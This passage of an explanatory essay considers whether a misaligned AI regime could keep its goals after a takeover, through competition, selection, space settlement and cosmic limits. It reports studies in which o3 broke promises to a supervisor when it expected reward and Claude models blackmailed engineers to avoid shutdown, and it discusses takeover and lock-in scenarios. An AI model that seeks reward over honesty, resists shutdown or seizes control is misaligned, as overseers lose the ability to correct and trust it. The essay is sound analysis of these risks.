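The first term is the covariance between the trait and the change in probability, so it is positive if answers that show the trait tend to become more likely. The second term covers changes in how strongly an answer shows the trait. It is zero for traits that can be read directly from the answer, such as flattery. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and a training step makes each of these 10% more likely and each of the others 10% less likely. The covariance is 0.05, so the share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 55%. The equation holds whether flattery caused the reward or only accompanied something that did.

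Soubki and colleagues tested this on a model with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user, and was rewarded only for correct answers. When the hints were right at least half the time, the model learned to follow almost every hint, including wrong ones. When they were right a quarter of the time or less, which is no better than guessing among four options, it learned to ignore them. The equation matched the measured change to within 0.033 on a scale where 1 means the hint always decides the answer.

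The equation only accounts for changes that have already happened, and Soubki and colleagues say it can't yet forecast a training run. But it does show a difficulty for any AI that trains a successor. Even if the theorem-provers rewarded exactly the right thing, the successor could pick up whatever other traits tended to appear in its best proofs.

An interest in the reward itself may spread this way. A model that wants to please its grader and a model that wants to do what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used false beliefs to tell them apart. One copy of a model learned from invented documents that the grader wants the task finished at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. Both copies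 then promised a supervisor not to use a tool they needed to complete a coding task.

The researchers did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, taken from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They recorded how often each version broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
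|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it predicted would earn a reward. The same trend appeared in harmless matters of coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership or the law, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. On two of the four main coding tests, though, the evidence for an increase was mixed.

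The trend may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. One null result on a different model doesn't overturn the finding about o3, but it counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers.

The difference could be due to how varied the training was, though nobody has shown this. Training reinforces a task-specific trick only in the kind of task where it works, but it reinforces working out what the grader wants in every task. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to hypothesize that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if it is rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues,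 introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to let researchers test explanations like this one with measurements, instead of relying mostly on qualitative arguments as they have so far.

How a reward-seeking AI would behave after a takeover depends on why it seeks reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that if it values the grader's approval for its own sake, its target becomes undefined when no grader is left. Such an AI might seize control of the reward process and protect that, or its behavior might change whenever its beliefs about what counts as reward changed. But it might instead please the grader in order to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding retraining. A takeover would then free it to pursue the goal it was already protecting. The experiment can't distinguish these two cases, which have opposite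 implications for how long a lock-in would last.

### How firmly training can instill values

A regime that wanted lasting successors would need to give them values that hold in situations they weren't trained on. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's progress on this. Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%.

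Examples in which the AI also explained its values worked much better, reducing the rate to about 3%, or 1% with more data. Kutasov and colleagues then got the same improvement from a much smaller, different set of examples in which Claude advises a user facing a dilemma. This training carried over from giving advice to situations where the AI itself had to act, and the resulting model also did best on a broader test of alignment.

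Training on dilemmas like those in the test carried over less well to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did. A regime that judged its successors by a fixed set of tests could similarly approve a system that pursued the right goal only in those tests.

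The most encouraging result for anyone trying to fix an AI's values comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who trained a model on texts about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and act) and stories about AIs that behave admirably. This training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in their experiments the gains in alignment persisted through later reinforcement learning. This is some evidence that further training doesn't always erode values, although it covers only one stage of training, not a long series of successors.

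The methods that did carry over relied heavily on a written statement of the values. In the advice experiment, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and without this step the misbehavior rate was 19% instead of about 1%. An AI can therefore already help instill values in another model when it has a good description of them. The theorem-provers would lack such a description if their goal were a messy set of habits left over from training. They could still correct a successor's answers by their own judgment, but this would teach it what they approve of in the cases they happened to consider.

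## Would competition and selection replace the original goals?

Even if the theorem-provers solved every problem of error and drift, so that no copy ever changed its goal, the dominant goals could still change if systems with other goals grew faster. Similarly, a country's main religion can change without a single conversion if followers of another religion have more children.

Under selection, agents that grow or copy themselves faster, or that win conflicts, come to make up more of the population. This requires that agents differ, that their copies or successors resemble them, and that the differences affect how fast they grow. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, gives the extreme human example of Catholicism, which prohibits birth control, and the Shakers, who forbade procreation. Tomasik considers such cases exceptional and thinks selection currently puts little pressure on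 human values.

Selection might put more pressure on AIs than on humans. Children often reject their parents' beliefs, which weakens the effect of selection, but an AI can copy its goal exactly. The exact copying that protects a goal within one system therefore also makes selection between systems more effective.

### Two routes to stable values

Hanson complains in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that discussions of lock-in mix up two processes. In one, a single power with stable values takes over the world and prevents any deviation from them. In the other, nobody takes over, but competition in a stable environment gradually makes the fittest values the most common. Values stop changing either way, but only a takeover preserves the values its ruler started with. A skeptic who relies on selection therefore predicts that the original lock-in would end, but values could still become stable in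 another way afterward.

Hanson's 2018 post *On Value Drift*, which Tomasik quotes, applies this to AI, arguing that even well-insulated AI values would drift because of "influence drift and competition". He means that the population's values would change as influence passed from some systems to others. The safeguards discussed so far wouldn't prevent this, because every theorem-prover could pass every test of its goal while the theorem-provers as a group lost control of the world.

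### How quickly a small advantage adds up

Let *d* be the difference in annual growth rates between a rival and the systems with the original goal. If *x* is the ratio of the rival's resources to theirs, then after *t* years

*x*(*t*) = *x*(0) e^(*dt*).

Suppose a rival starts with one millionth of all resources, and the theorem-provers' growth rate is 0.1 percentage points a year lower than the rival's. The rival catches up when e^(0.001*t*) reaches a million, which takes about 13,800 years. If both grow at the same rate, the ratio between them never changes.

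| Rival's growth advantage per year | Time for the rival to go from one millionth of all resources to half |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1,400 years |
| 0.1% | 13,800 years |
| 0.001% | 1.4 million years |
| 0.00001% | 138 million years |

The rival's starting size matters much less than its advantage. A rival that started a thousand times smaller would need only 50% more time. The change would be easy to overlook for most of the process. In the 0.1% case, the rival holds only about 1% of all resources after 9,200 years, then takes just 4,600 more to reach half.

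Under a persistent growth gap, the original goal is quite safe for a long time and then loses its majority fairly quickly. The risk therefore rises over time, unlike the constant hazard rate that fits the lifespans of ancient empires. To keep this rival below 1% of resources for a million years, the theorem-provers would have to hold the gap under about 0.001% a year.

The model assumes that the advantage persists and that the rival can find or take enough resources to keep growing. Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) distinguishes two ways for one kind of agent to outcompete another. It can take the other's resources until the other dies out, or it can claim so much new territory that the other's share of the total shrinks. If every power could defend what it already had, the theorem-provers might keep their planets and their goal forever while becoming a negligible part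 of civilization. Their goal would no longer govern the world, and in that sense their lock-in would have ended, even though they had lost nothing.

### Compete first, spend later

The usual reply is that almost any goal gives an AI the same reasons to grow, so the gap in the model may be zero. Suppose the theorem-provers share the world with an AI that wants to make paper clips. Neither gains much by using its resources on theorems or paper clips right away, because investing them in mines and factories would produce far more later. Both therefore build the same factories and weapons, and they behave differently only once they are safe from each other.

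In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi traces this argument to Carl Shulman in 2012 and says that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano elaborated it the next year. In the 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses it under Christiano's later name for it, the "strategy-stealing assumption". If the assumption holds, an agent's success depends on its planning, technology and starting resources rather than its goals, so selection would not favor an agent that wants to prove theorems over one that wants to make paper clips, or the reverse.

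In Tomasik's account, Christiano explains why nature looks so different by pointing out that most evolved creatures follow fixed, short-term strategies. Those that want to help others do so now, while those that want power accumulate it and soon prevail. Agents that plan far enough ahead would all seek power first, whatever they wanted it for, though selection would still favor patience. Tomasik agrees that patient investors do better in the long run, but doubts that caring about the distant future gives much advantage over selfish rivals who also plan strategically.

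Carlsmith thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways, but his concern is whether good values can compete, and many of the handicaps he lists would not apply to a misaligned AI. Good agents might refuse to lie or steal, reject a strategy because it caused suffering, or have to protect fragile biological humans. The theorem-provers have no such scruples or dependents, so the reply works better for them than for a humane civilization, though they would still face some handicaps.

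Guarding a goal uses resources. Storing it takes almost none, but testing, supervising and resetting the systems that act on it could take many. Carlsmith observes that an agent that doesn't care what its successors value can skip this work. Suppose a power that reinvests all its output grows by 10% a year. If the theorem-provers use 1% of their output to guard their goal, they grow by 9.9%, which gives the 0.1% gap in the model. A rival that doesn't guard its goal and starts with a millionth of the world's resources would catch up in 13,800 years.

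The expense would matter less in a mature economy. If growth slowed to 0.01% a year, the same 1% expense would produce a gap in growth rates of only 0.0001 percentage points, and the rival would need almost 14 million years. Guarding a goal might also offset some of its own expense, since a power whose parts develop different goals may waste resources on internal conflict.

The theorem-provers could also easily be impatient, valuing theorems today above theorems in the distant future, because training rewarded their predecessor for each new theorem. Suppose they discount later theorems by 5% a year and otherwise care only about the total number. While their resources grow by more than 5% a year, they will still reinvest everything, because waiting brings more theorems than the discount takes away. When growth falls below 5%, they will start spending resources on proofs, while a rival that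 doesn't discount will keep investing. Selection would then remove impatient theorem-provers, but patient ones with the same ultimate goal could survive.

Putting off a goal in order to compete becomes a problem if competition never ends. AIs that want to prove theorems but must always invest to stay safe would prove few theorems beyond those they need for engineering and defense. They would still have their original goal, but an observer would see a civilization devoted to expansion. The argument that any goal can compete therefore holds only if it eventually becomes safe to stop competing.

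Caution can also slow self-improvement. Tomasik notes that competing AI systems may face pressure to improve themselves quickly even if this makes their goals less secure. Suppose each new generation of AI doubles a power's resources, and a reckless power introduces a new generation every 10 years. The theorem-provers take 11 years because they use the extra year to check each successor's goal. A reckless rival that started with a millionth of their resources would catch up in about 2,200 years, far sooner than in the example of a 1% overhead for guarding.

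But this race probably wouldn't last that long. If 20 generations were enough to reach technological maturity, the reckless power would finish in 200 years and the theorem-provers in 220. The reckless power would never gain more than a factor of four on the theorem-provers. That would make little difference if it started out a million times smaller, but it could be decisive if the two were of similar size. The slowdown from caution is therefore most dangerous early on, when several AI systems are close to equal and a small lead might win a war.

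The theorem-provers could not copy a rival that valued growth for its own sake. Carlsmith calls such agents "locusts" and imagines one burning up most of a galaxy to reach the next galaxy 1% faster. A paper-clip maker wouldn't do this, because it wants the galaxy for paper clips. Two powers with a use for the galaxy could agree not to waste it, but locusts have no reason to accept such an agreement.

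So the reply shows that selection need not favor some long-term goals over most others, but it doesn't show that the growth gap is exactly zero. Even a small gap could decide the outcome if competition continued long enough, unless resource ownership or some limit on competition stopped it from mattering.

### Would ownership fix the balance of power?

In 2014, Christiano gave an economic argument that AI could freeze the balance between different values. In the simplest version, whoever controls resources now also controls what those resources produce later. Those whose values favor spending gradually lose their share to those whose values favor investment. Once those who favor investment control nearly everything, the shares stop changing, and someone with 1% of the world's resources can expect to keep 1% for a very long time.

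The distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had no such predictable effect on the present. Christiano argued that this is because people have been the most important resource, and nobody can control the people of the next generation. A rich family can't determine its grandchildren's values or own the workers its businesses will need. Advanced AI would change this by making human labor nearly worthless and concentrating value in machines, land, natural resources and ideas, which owners can control much better than they can control people. Christiano found the resulting "crystallization of influence" plausible but far from certain, and warned that much of that influence might pass to machines with alien values.

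If this is right, several misaligned AI powers could share the world for ages without any displacing the others. Tomasik objects that some investments do better than others. Someone who put money into Google kept a larger share than someone who chose the failed retailer Pets.com. In comments that Tomasik quotes, Christiano agreed that the argument implies only that shares are static "in expectation", and that actual shares could vary considerably.

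That concession matters a lot over long periods. Suppose two AI powers start with equal resources and the same average growth rate, but luck independently moves each one's growth up or down by about 1% a year. One would typically have about four times as much as the other after 10,000 years, and more than a million times as much after a million years. One goal would nearly disappear even though neither had an advantage. The powers could prevent this by each holding a share of everything, as investors do with index funds, but they would need a way to enforce each other's claims.

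Tomasik's other objection is that systems of ownership collapse. Wars and revolutions have destroyed almost every seemingly robust political institution, and they don't redistribute wealth at random. Countries may unite against a power because it is growing too strong, or join it because resistance looks hopeless. Christiano acknowledged that if 10% of people held some value, everyone else might organize to stamp it out. The same could happen to the theorem-provers, however well they invested. The capital-ownership argument is therefore useful for understanding a peaceful world with secure property, but a group of AI powers would first have to create such a world.

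### What could stop competition among AI powers

Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He identifies three conditions that could prevent it: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, and a strong advantage for defense. He is concerned with humanity's ability to choose its future, but AI powers with conflicting goals would face the same problem.

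His historical example is farming. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people per acre, so farmers usually won when the two fought over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. This could happen without anyone preferring it, and Stone Age people had no way to prevent it.

A world government run by a single AI could ban practices that would otherwise give its subjects a competitive advantage, but the bans would last only as long as the government did. The AI might gain the power to impose them through a burst of economic growth. Britain's share of the world economy rose from about 1% to about 15% during the industrial revolution, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take some future country from about 15% to 95%.

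AI systems might be better than governments at making binding agreements. They could show each other their code, for example, or jointly build robots that enforce a treaty. Assadi doubts that anyone can count on this, because a neural network's code may be no more transparent to the network than our brains are to us. Joint engineering also gives each side a chance to cheat. In a 2015 contest, programmers wrote software to check whether an object was a nuclear warhead, as a fictional disarmament treaty required. The winning program looked legitimate but could identify an object with very little fissile material as a real weapon. Copies of the theorem-prover would find it easier to cooperate with each other, since agents that share a goal have much less reason to cheat.

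A power that nobody can conquer can survive even if it is inefficient. Before ships could reach the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, for instance, the hunter-gatherers there had no need to compete with farmers. Defense might become similarly strong between star systems, and AIs that still had the goal of proving theorems by then could spend their resources on it instead of on competition.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these conditions, its probability is at least

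P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defense),

where each later probability assumes that the earlier conditions are absent. Someone who gives each condition an even chance should put the probability of an evolutionary future at 12.5% or more. To get this minimum below 1%, the same person would need to be almost 80% confident in each. Assadi doesn't argue for particular numbers. The real probability could be higher than the minimum, because a world government could exist and still fail to control competition.

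Finnveden and colleagues expect technological maturity to make a regime safer, since no new invention could upset its rule. But Assadi argues that rapid change in the modern world has also protected inefficient practices, because what works at one level of technology stops working before it can spread everywhere. If technology stopped changing, selection would have enough time to spread the practices that work best. Maturity would therefore help a ruler without rivals, but if rivals persisted, small differences between them could eventually decide the outcome.

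### Would one AI split into rivals?

An AI that controlled the whole world would face no outside competition, but its copies could still compete with each other. Bostrom thinks that only a single dominant institution, or singleton, could control evolution over the long run. If several powers each restrained competition at home and became less productive as a result, a power that didn't would outgrow them, and selection "would simply reemerge at a higher level".

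Bostrom adds that the singleton would have to manage its "internal ecology" to prevent challenges from within. Random copying errors are easier to guard against, because a designer could encrypt a self-replicating machine's instructions so that almost any accidental change would destroy the machine rather than produce a working variant. But encryption doesn't protect against new traits that result from learning, improving a mind or combining parts of different minds. Preventing all such variants might require a completely static society with no experiments or reorganizations.

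The way a regime manages its copies could also cause harmful selection. Suppose one copy in a million skips the checks on its goal and therefore produces 5% more than the others, and the regime reallocates all its hardware each year in proportion to output. The careless copy and its descendants would control half of the hardware after about 280 years, even though none of them had rebelled or broken a rule about resources. They would then be the majority in any vote on whether the regime had kept its original goal.

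The regime could avoid this by giving each department a fixed budget or by replacing successful copies with the stored original. Bostrom suggests taxing the dangerous types of agent and subsidizing the desired ones, so that the regime decides which types can thrive. These measures reduce output, but a ruler without competitors can tolerate that. The larger difficulty is recognizing which types to tax, because the regime may subsidize the careless copies if they look like unusually good engineers.

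Selection might even help a group of copies stay united. In 2010 work on whole-brain emulations (software copies of human minds), Carl Shulman argued that competition would favor "superorganisms", groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Copies that accept deletion after finishing a task, for example, can't grow into a faction of experienced dissidents. A group of such copies should beat one whose members hoard resources and fight over promotions.

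Competition between groups would therefore favor the discipline that a lasting regime needs, but it wouldn't protect the original goal, because a disciplined group could be loyal to any goal. The pressure for discipline would also weaken after one group had defeated the rest. The winner would no longer lose anything to outsiders when its members became selfish, while a selfish copy could still gain at the expense of the others. If training left the theorem-provers caring about who gets credit for each proof, their unity could start to fail once they had defeated their common rivals.

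*The Future of Human Evolution* also describes how rivals might unite permanently. Humans can change sides, but advanced minds might let others inspect them and then alter their own motives so that they could never leave an alliance. The alliance that won a war could then stay together forever. A mixed group of AI systems might lock in a compromise between their goals in this way, after competition had decided which systems took part. The theorem-provers' goal might survive, but only as one part of the compromise.

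### What selection might favor

If competition continues, the likely winners are agents that put everything into growth. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a wave of colonization in which each colony launches "seeds" toward more distant stars. Without enforceable property rights in unclaimed star systems, only colonists with the highest sustainable average speed stay near the leading edge. Anyone who stops to use resources for another purpose falls behind. The colonists at the front need not have chosen to live this way, because those who live differently are no longer among them.

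The result depends on how many rounds of selection take place. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, points out that Hanson's colonists travel short distances, so selection acts on them over many generations. Colonists who travel very long distances go through few generations, so internal competition may lead them to different strategies. Crossing 100,000 light-years would take about 20,000 generations of colonies in hops of 5 light-years, but only ten in hops of 10,000. Hanson (2008) also stresses that our descendants' behavior will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era, and he predicts the expansion-focused outcome for a frontier without such coordination.

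Bostrom describes how the same pressure could transform minds. In one scenario, software minds buy more and more of their abilities from specialized providers, because a mind that does its own arithmetic or makes its own decisions is less efficient. Eventually no complete minds remain, and the economy may contain no conscious beings. In another, minds remain conscious but spend their whole lives on repetitive work, because play, friendship and art no longer help them compete.

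Modern people mostly want sex, love and a manageable family, not as many descendants as possible. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium. If technology and society stopped changing, he expects people would evolve a direct desire for offspring or an aversion to birth control. Newly trained AI systems might also start far out of equilibrium. A similar process among them could be much faster, since software can copy itself in moments and the copies don't need to grow up.

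The theorem-provers' interest in mathematics could fade in the same way. At first, they might value every theorem and devote a few resources to results with no practical use. Variants that proved only what helped them build better mines, computers and weapons would grow slightly faster. Assadi compares leftover interests like these to the feet that whales lost. After enough generations, the dominant systems might still do a lot of mathematics but care only about theorems that helped them expand.

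This outcome may last as long as the lock-in it replaced. Karnofsky calls it "predictable competitive dynamics" and distinguishes it from both a regime that fixes whatever values it chooses and a future that stays unpredictable. Rulers could change while the type of agent in power stayed much the same. An observer might not be able to predict which system would control a planet in a million years, but could be fairly confident that it would try to expand. It is unclear whether humans would be any better off.

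But competition might not settle on a single type. Carlsmith doubts that competitiveness can be measured on one scale, because A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. For example, planners that cooperate might defeat locusts, cheats might exploit the planners, and locusts might overrun the cheats. The dominant goals would then keep changing without approaching a final state. Carlsmith also imagines a world where strategies constantly adapt, more like an ecosystem than a universe full of identical machines.

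## Could one goal hold across interstellar distances and billions of years?

A ruler can watch its copies and step in within seconds on a single planet, but not across a galaxy. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years wide, so a message from one side to the other would take 100,000 years to arrive, and a reply would take as long again. If the theorem-provers turned the galaxy into hardware, no center could supervise the distant settlements. A settlement could change its goal, build an army and fight a war before anyone on Earth heard that its goal had changed.

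### The limits of communication

Even nearby settlements would be hard to govern. In *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018), Torres gives the example of a planet about 20 light-years away. A ship traveling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80 years to get there, and news of its arrival would take another 20 to come back. After that, each message and its reply would take 40 years. If AI systems did everything a thousand times faster than people, that would give a settlement as much time to change as a human society has in 40,000 years.

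Between galaxies, the expansion of space sets a stricter limit. A signal that leaves Earth today can eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.6 billion light-years away, but none beyond that. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats this distance as a budget. A ship moving at a fraction *v* of light speed uses up *R*/*v* of the budget to reach a galaxy at distance *R*, and each later message between that galaxy and home uses up another *R*. The greatest distance that still allows *n* messages is therefore

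*R* = 16.6*v* / (1 + *vn*) billion light-years.

This is the farthest galaxy the ships can ever reach when *n* = 0, and the farthest from which a new settlement can report home when *n* = 1. If the ships travel at 26% of light speed, half of the volume they eventually settle is too far away to report home. Near light speed, the share rises to seven eighths. Orders from the home galaxy could still reach many of these settlements for a while, but no reply could ever arrive to show whether they were obeyed. This limit doesn't apply between galaxies held together by gravity, where messages are delayed but still arrive.

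How far the theorem-provers would spread depends on what they want. Olson points out that a superintelligence that cares only about its home galaxy gains nothing from settlements that can never send anything back. If the theorem-provers want a growing store of theorems at home, they would stop at the distance beyond which settlements could not send theorems back. If they want theorems to exist anywhere, they would keep going, even though much of their territory could never send anything home.

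### Would distant settlements become enemies?

Torres argues that human settlements in space would grow apart until they fought. People on different planets would evolve differently, redesign their bodies and minds, and develop their own languages, religions and governments. Eventually they would be too different to trust each other. Each settlement would arm itself for defense, and its neighbors would suspect it of preparing an attack and arm too. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even when everyone wants peace.

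On Earth, a government with police and courts can break the spiral, but no government could respond in time across light-years. Torres thinks deterrence would also fail because, with billions of civilizations in range, the victim of an attack might not know whom to punish. Torres concludes that for space colonization "the longer the delay, the better", in an academic paper quoted in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018).

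Deudney's *Dark Skies* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about settlements much closer to Earth. It warns that a humanity spread over several planets would be highly prone to total war, and that the technology for moving asteroids could produce bombs millions of times as destructive as all nuclear weapons. A published reply to Torres, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, argues that the picture of inevitable conflict is largely flawed and that delaying settlement is more dangerous.

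The argument applies only partly to AI. Exact copies would start with the same language and goal, and they would not evolve as isolated animal populations do. But the security dilemma requires only doubt about the other side's goals, and delay creates that doubt even among loyal copies. Suppose each settlement has a one-in-a-million chance per year of drifting to another goal. A message from the far side of the galaxy takes 100,000 years to arrive. Even if it proves that the sender was loyal when it was sent, there is a 9.5% chance that the sender has drifted since. So two settlements could each have reason to arm against the other even if both still wanted only theorems.

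### Sending the goal with the ships

Finnveden and colleagues reply that settlements would stay true to the original without supervision if every expedition had stable values. Settlements may come to pursue the goal in different ways, but they could all carry the same fixed procedure for resolving those differences when they meet. For example, they could consult the stored original, which every expedition would carry, and accept its verdict.

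This reply assumes that local learning changes a settlement's methods but not its goal. The same paper gives a reason to doubt this. It recommends that an institution rely on a central source to interpret a complex goal, as far as communication allows, because parts that each keep their own version would probably acquire slightly different values and might come into conflict. Communication between distant stars would allow very little of this. The fixed procedure is also vulnerable to drift, because a settlement whose goal has changed has no reason to accept a verdict against its new goal unless it still values the procedure or fears the other side.

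Expeditions that left after technological maturity would have much less to learn, but expeditions could leave much earlier. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small craft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. On arrival, the craft could build radio telescopes to receive further instructions. Such updates would keep settlements similar, but if the settlements obeyed every update, a mistake at home would spread through the whole network at the speed of light. Settlements that rejected the updates they distrusted would gradually diverge.

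The number of settlements also matters. If the theorem-provers settle 100 billion star systems, and each settlement has a one-in-a-million chance of ever changing its goal, about 100,000 will change. Keeping one goal in every settlement is therefore far harder than keeping it in most of them. The outcome then depends on whether the settlements that change can outgrow or conquer the rest.

### Can anyone conquer a star?

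Defense dominance means that holding territory takes far fewer resources than conquering it. This might be true between stars because an attacker has to carry its forces across light-years and slow them down on arrival, while the defender has the energy of a whole star. MacAskill thinks widespread space settlement could plausibly make defense dominance last indefinitely.

History gives some reason for doubt. Castles and trenches favored defenders only until someone found a better way to attack, and Torres adds that defenses have often lagged behind weapons. Destroying a settlement could also be much easier than capturing it, because a projectile doesn't have to slow down. One kilogram moving at half the speed of light carries as much energy as about three million tons of TNT. A projectile launched from 10 light-years away at 99% of light speed would arrive only about five weeks after the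 light from its launch. Nobody knows whether the best possible defense could stop such an attack. If it could, defenders at technological maturity would keep their advantage much longer than castles did, because no new weapon would overturn it.

Strong defense would preserve the first division of territory even if nobody ruled the whole. If settlers kept whatever they reached first, the groups that were most powerful when settlement began could hold their star systems indefinitely. If the systems were auctioned instead, the richest groups at the time would have the advantage. Owners might later trade or give away some systems, but MacAskill expects the starting shares to have a very strong influence on the final ones. A misaligned AI that launched first could shut humans out of nearly all of space without governing it centrally.

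But when defense is easier than attack, whoever controls a settlement can keep it even if their goals change. If one settlement in a theorem-proving civilization came to prefer writing poetry, neighbors that kept the original goal couldn't retake it. If attack were easier, they could destroy it, but it could also destroy them. Strong defense therefore makes a sudden overthrow less likely but a gradual split harder to reverse.

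### Natural disasters and the end of the Sun

Asteroids and supervolcanoes pose little threat even to a regime confined to Earth, since nuclear-powered machines could survive years without sunlight. A large enough object could melt the planet's surface, but such impacts are extremely rare. Finnveden and colleagues note that even the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, the largest to hit Earth in the last 100 million years, did its global damage mainly through the atmosphere. They also expect future technology to be very good at detecting and deflecting asteroids.

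The aging Sun is a much firmer limit. It will probably consume Earth in seven to eight billion years, so a regime that never left Earth would end by then unless it prevented this. A few million years should be more than enough time to reach other stars. A regime that wanted only to survive could settle a handful of nearby systems, where messages between them would take a few years.

Rarer physical events are harder to rule out, because the universe is almost 14 billion years old and people have studied it scientifically for only a few hundred years. One possibility is vacuum decay. Space might be only temporarily stable, and a change to a more stable state would spread at about the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, including backup copies. Torres mentions speculation that a powerful particle accelerator could trigger such a change. If so, a single hostile settlement might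 be able to destroy all the others.

*Is Our Universe Likely to Decay within 20 Billion Years?* argues that the universe is more likely than not to decay within the next 19 billion years. If the decay rate is constant, a 50% chance of surviving that long implies less than a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of surviving a trillion years. The argument, which doesn't rest on any sign of decay, is that if the universe lasted much longer, random fluctuations in empty space would produce so many observers that our orderly observations would be highly atypical. This is a weak basis for a date because it depends on a disputed assumption that we should expect to be typical.

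Even if nothing like this happens, physics eventually ends every civilization. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* puts that end more than 10^50 years away, so it hardly matters to a dispute about millions, billions or even trillions of years.

### When would aliens arrive?

Finnveden and colleagues consider alien civilizations the most likely threat to a very long lock-in. A dominant institution can prevent rivals from arising in its own territory, but aliens could already be at least as powerful as it is when the two first meet.

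*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates when this might happen. It models "grabby" civilizations, which all expand at the same speed, visibly change the space they control and stop where they meet each other. The model has three parameters: how many unlikely steps lead to such a civilization, how often one arises and how fast it spreads.

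The unlikely steps, or "hard steps", are stages in the evolution of advanced life that would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance that life completes *n* of them within a time *T* is proportional to *T*^*n*. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as their middle estimate of *n*, based partly on the timing of events in Earth's history. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance of producing advanced life. Most advanced life should therefore appear on long-lived planets in the distant future, which makes humanity look surprisingly early. The model's explanation is that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, so advanced life that sees an empty sky has to appear before then.

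Hanson and colleagues estimated how often grabby civilizations arise by assuming that today is a typical date for one to begin. They inferred the speed of expansion from the fact that we see none, since slow civilizations would appear as large altered regions in our sky, while fast ones arrive soon after their light does. On these assumptions, grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and we could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. Durham University's *Scientists' model suggests alien encounters are on the horizon* (2021) gives the time until a meeting as roughly a billion years, the figure Hanson uses to argue that no lock-in on Earth could last forever.

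Cook (2022), in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, found that whether we should expect to encounter grabby aliens depends heavily on how we should reason from our own existence. Under the "self-indication assumption", we should reason as if we were picked at random from all possible observers. This favors a universe with many civilizations like ours, and Cook concludes that grabby aliens almost certainly lie in our future. Under the "self-sampling assumption", we should reason as if we were picked only from observers who actually exist, and Cook puts the chance that we will never encounter grabby aliens at about 85%.

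Cook argues that Hanson and colleagues implicitly relied on the self-sampling assumption but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Humanity looks very early only if there are many hard steps and some planets stay habitable for a very long time. Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence is evidence against that combination because it would make us so unusual. The 85% figure is also sensitive to whether planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life. If we knew they could, the self-sampling assumption, too, would make grabby aliens likely.

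In two of Cook's illustrative worlds, aliens become visible from Earth after a median of 1.5 billion and 20 billion years. Finnveden and colleagues infer from Cook's results that the wait is probably billions of years even on assumptions that favor aliens, so aliens are unlikely to disturb a lock-in over the next few million years. This confidence depends partly on our being able to see aliens before they arrive. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread without visibly changing whole galaxies. If so, seeing no sign of aliens would be weaker evidence that nobody is expanding nearby.

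Contact with another civilization might not end the lock-in. In Hanson and colleagues' model, civilizations stop expanding where they meet, and strong defense could make that realistic. If invasion were possible, its outcome would be hard to predict, but an invader would need many millions of years to cross a civilization's territory, which the model predicts will come to include between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

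The model also doesn't require a civilization to have a single ruler or goal. In response to a question about communication delays, the Foresight Institute's *A Simple Model of Grabby Aliens* explains that a "civilization" in the model just starts in one place and spreads. The estimate of when aliens would arrive is therefore the same whether the theorem-provers stay united or split into a million factions.

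### The era of isolation

In the very distant future, contact with anyone outside our group of galaxies would become impossible. Ord (2021) explains in *The Edges of Our Universe* that gravity holds the Milky Way together with the 54 other galaxies of the Local Group, while the expansion of space carries other groups away. The expansion is accelerating, and distances between groups will eventually double about every 12 billion years. In about 150 billion years, even light will no longer be able to cross from one group to the next. Two other calculations give about 100 billion and 175 billion years. All three estimates assume that the expansion will keep accelerating, which the standard model of cosmology predicts but some evidence calls into question.

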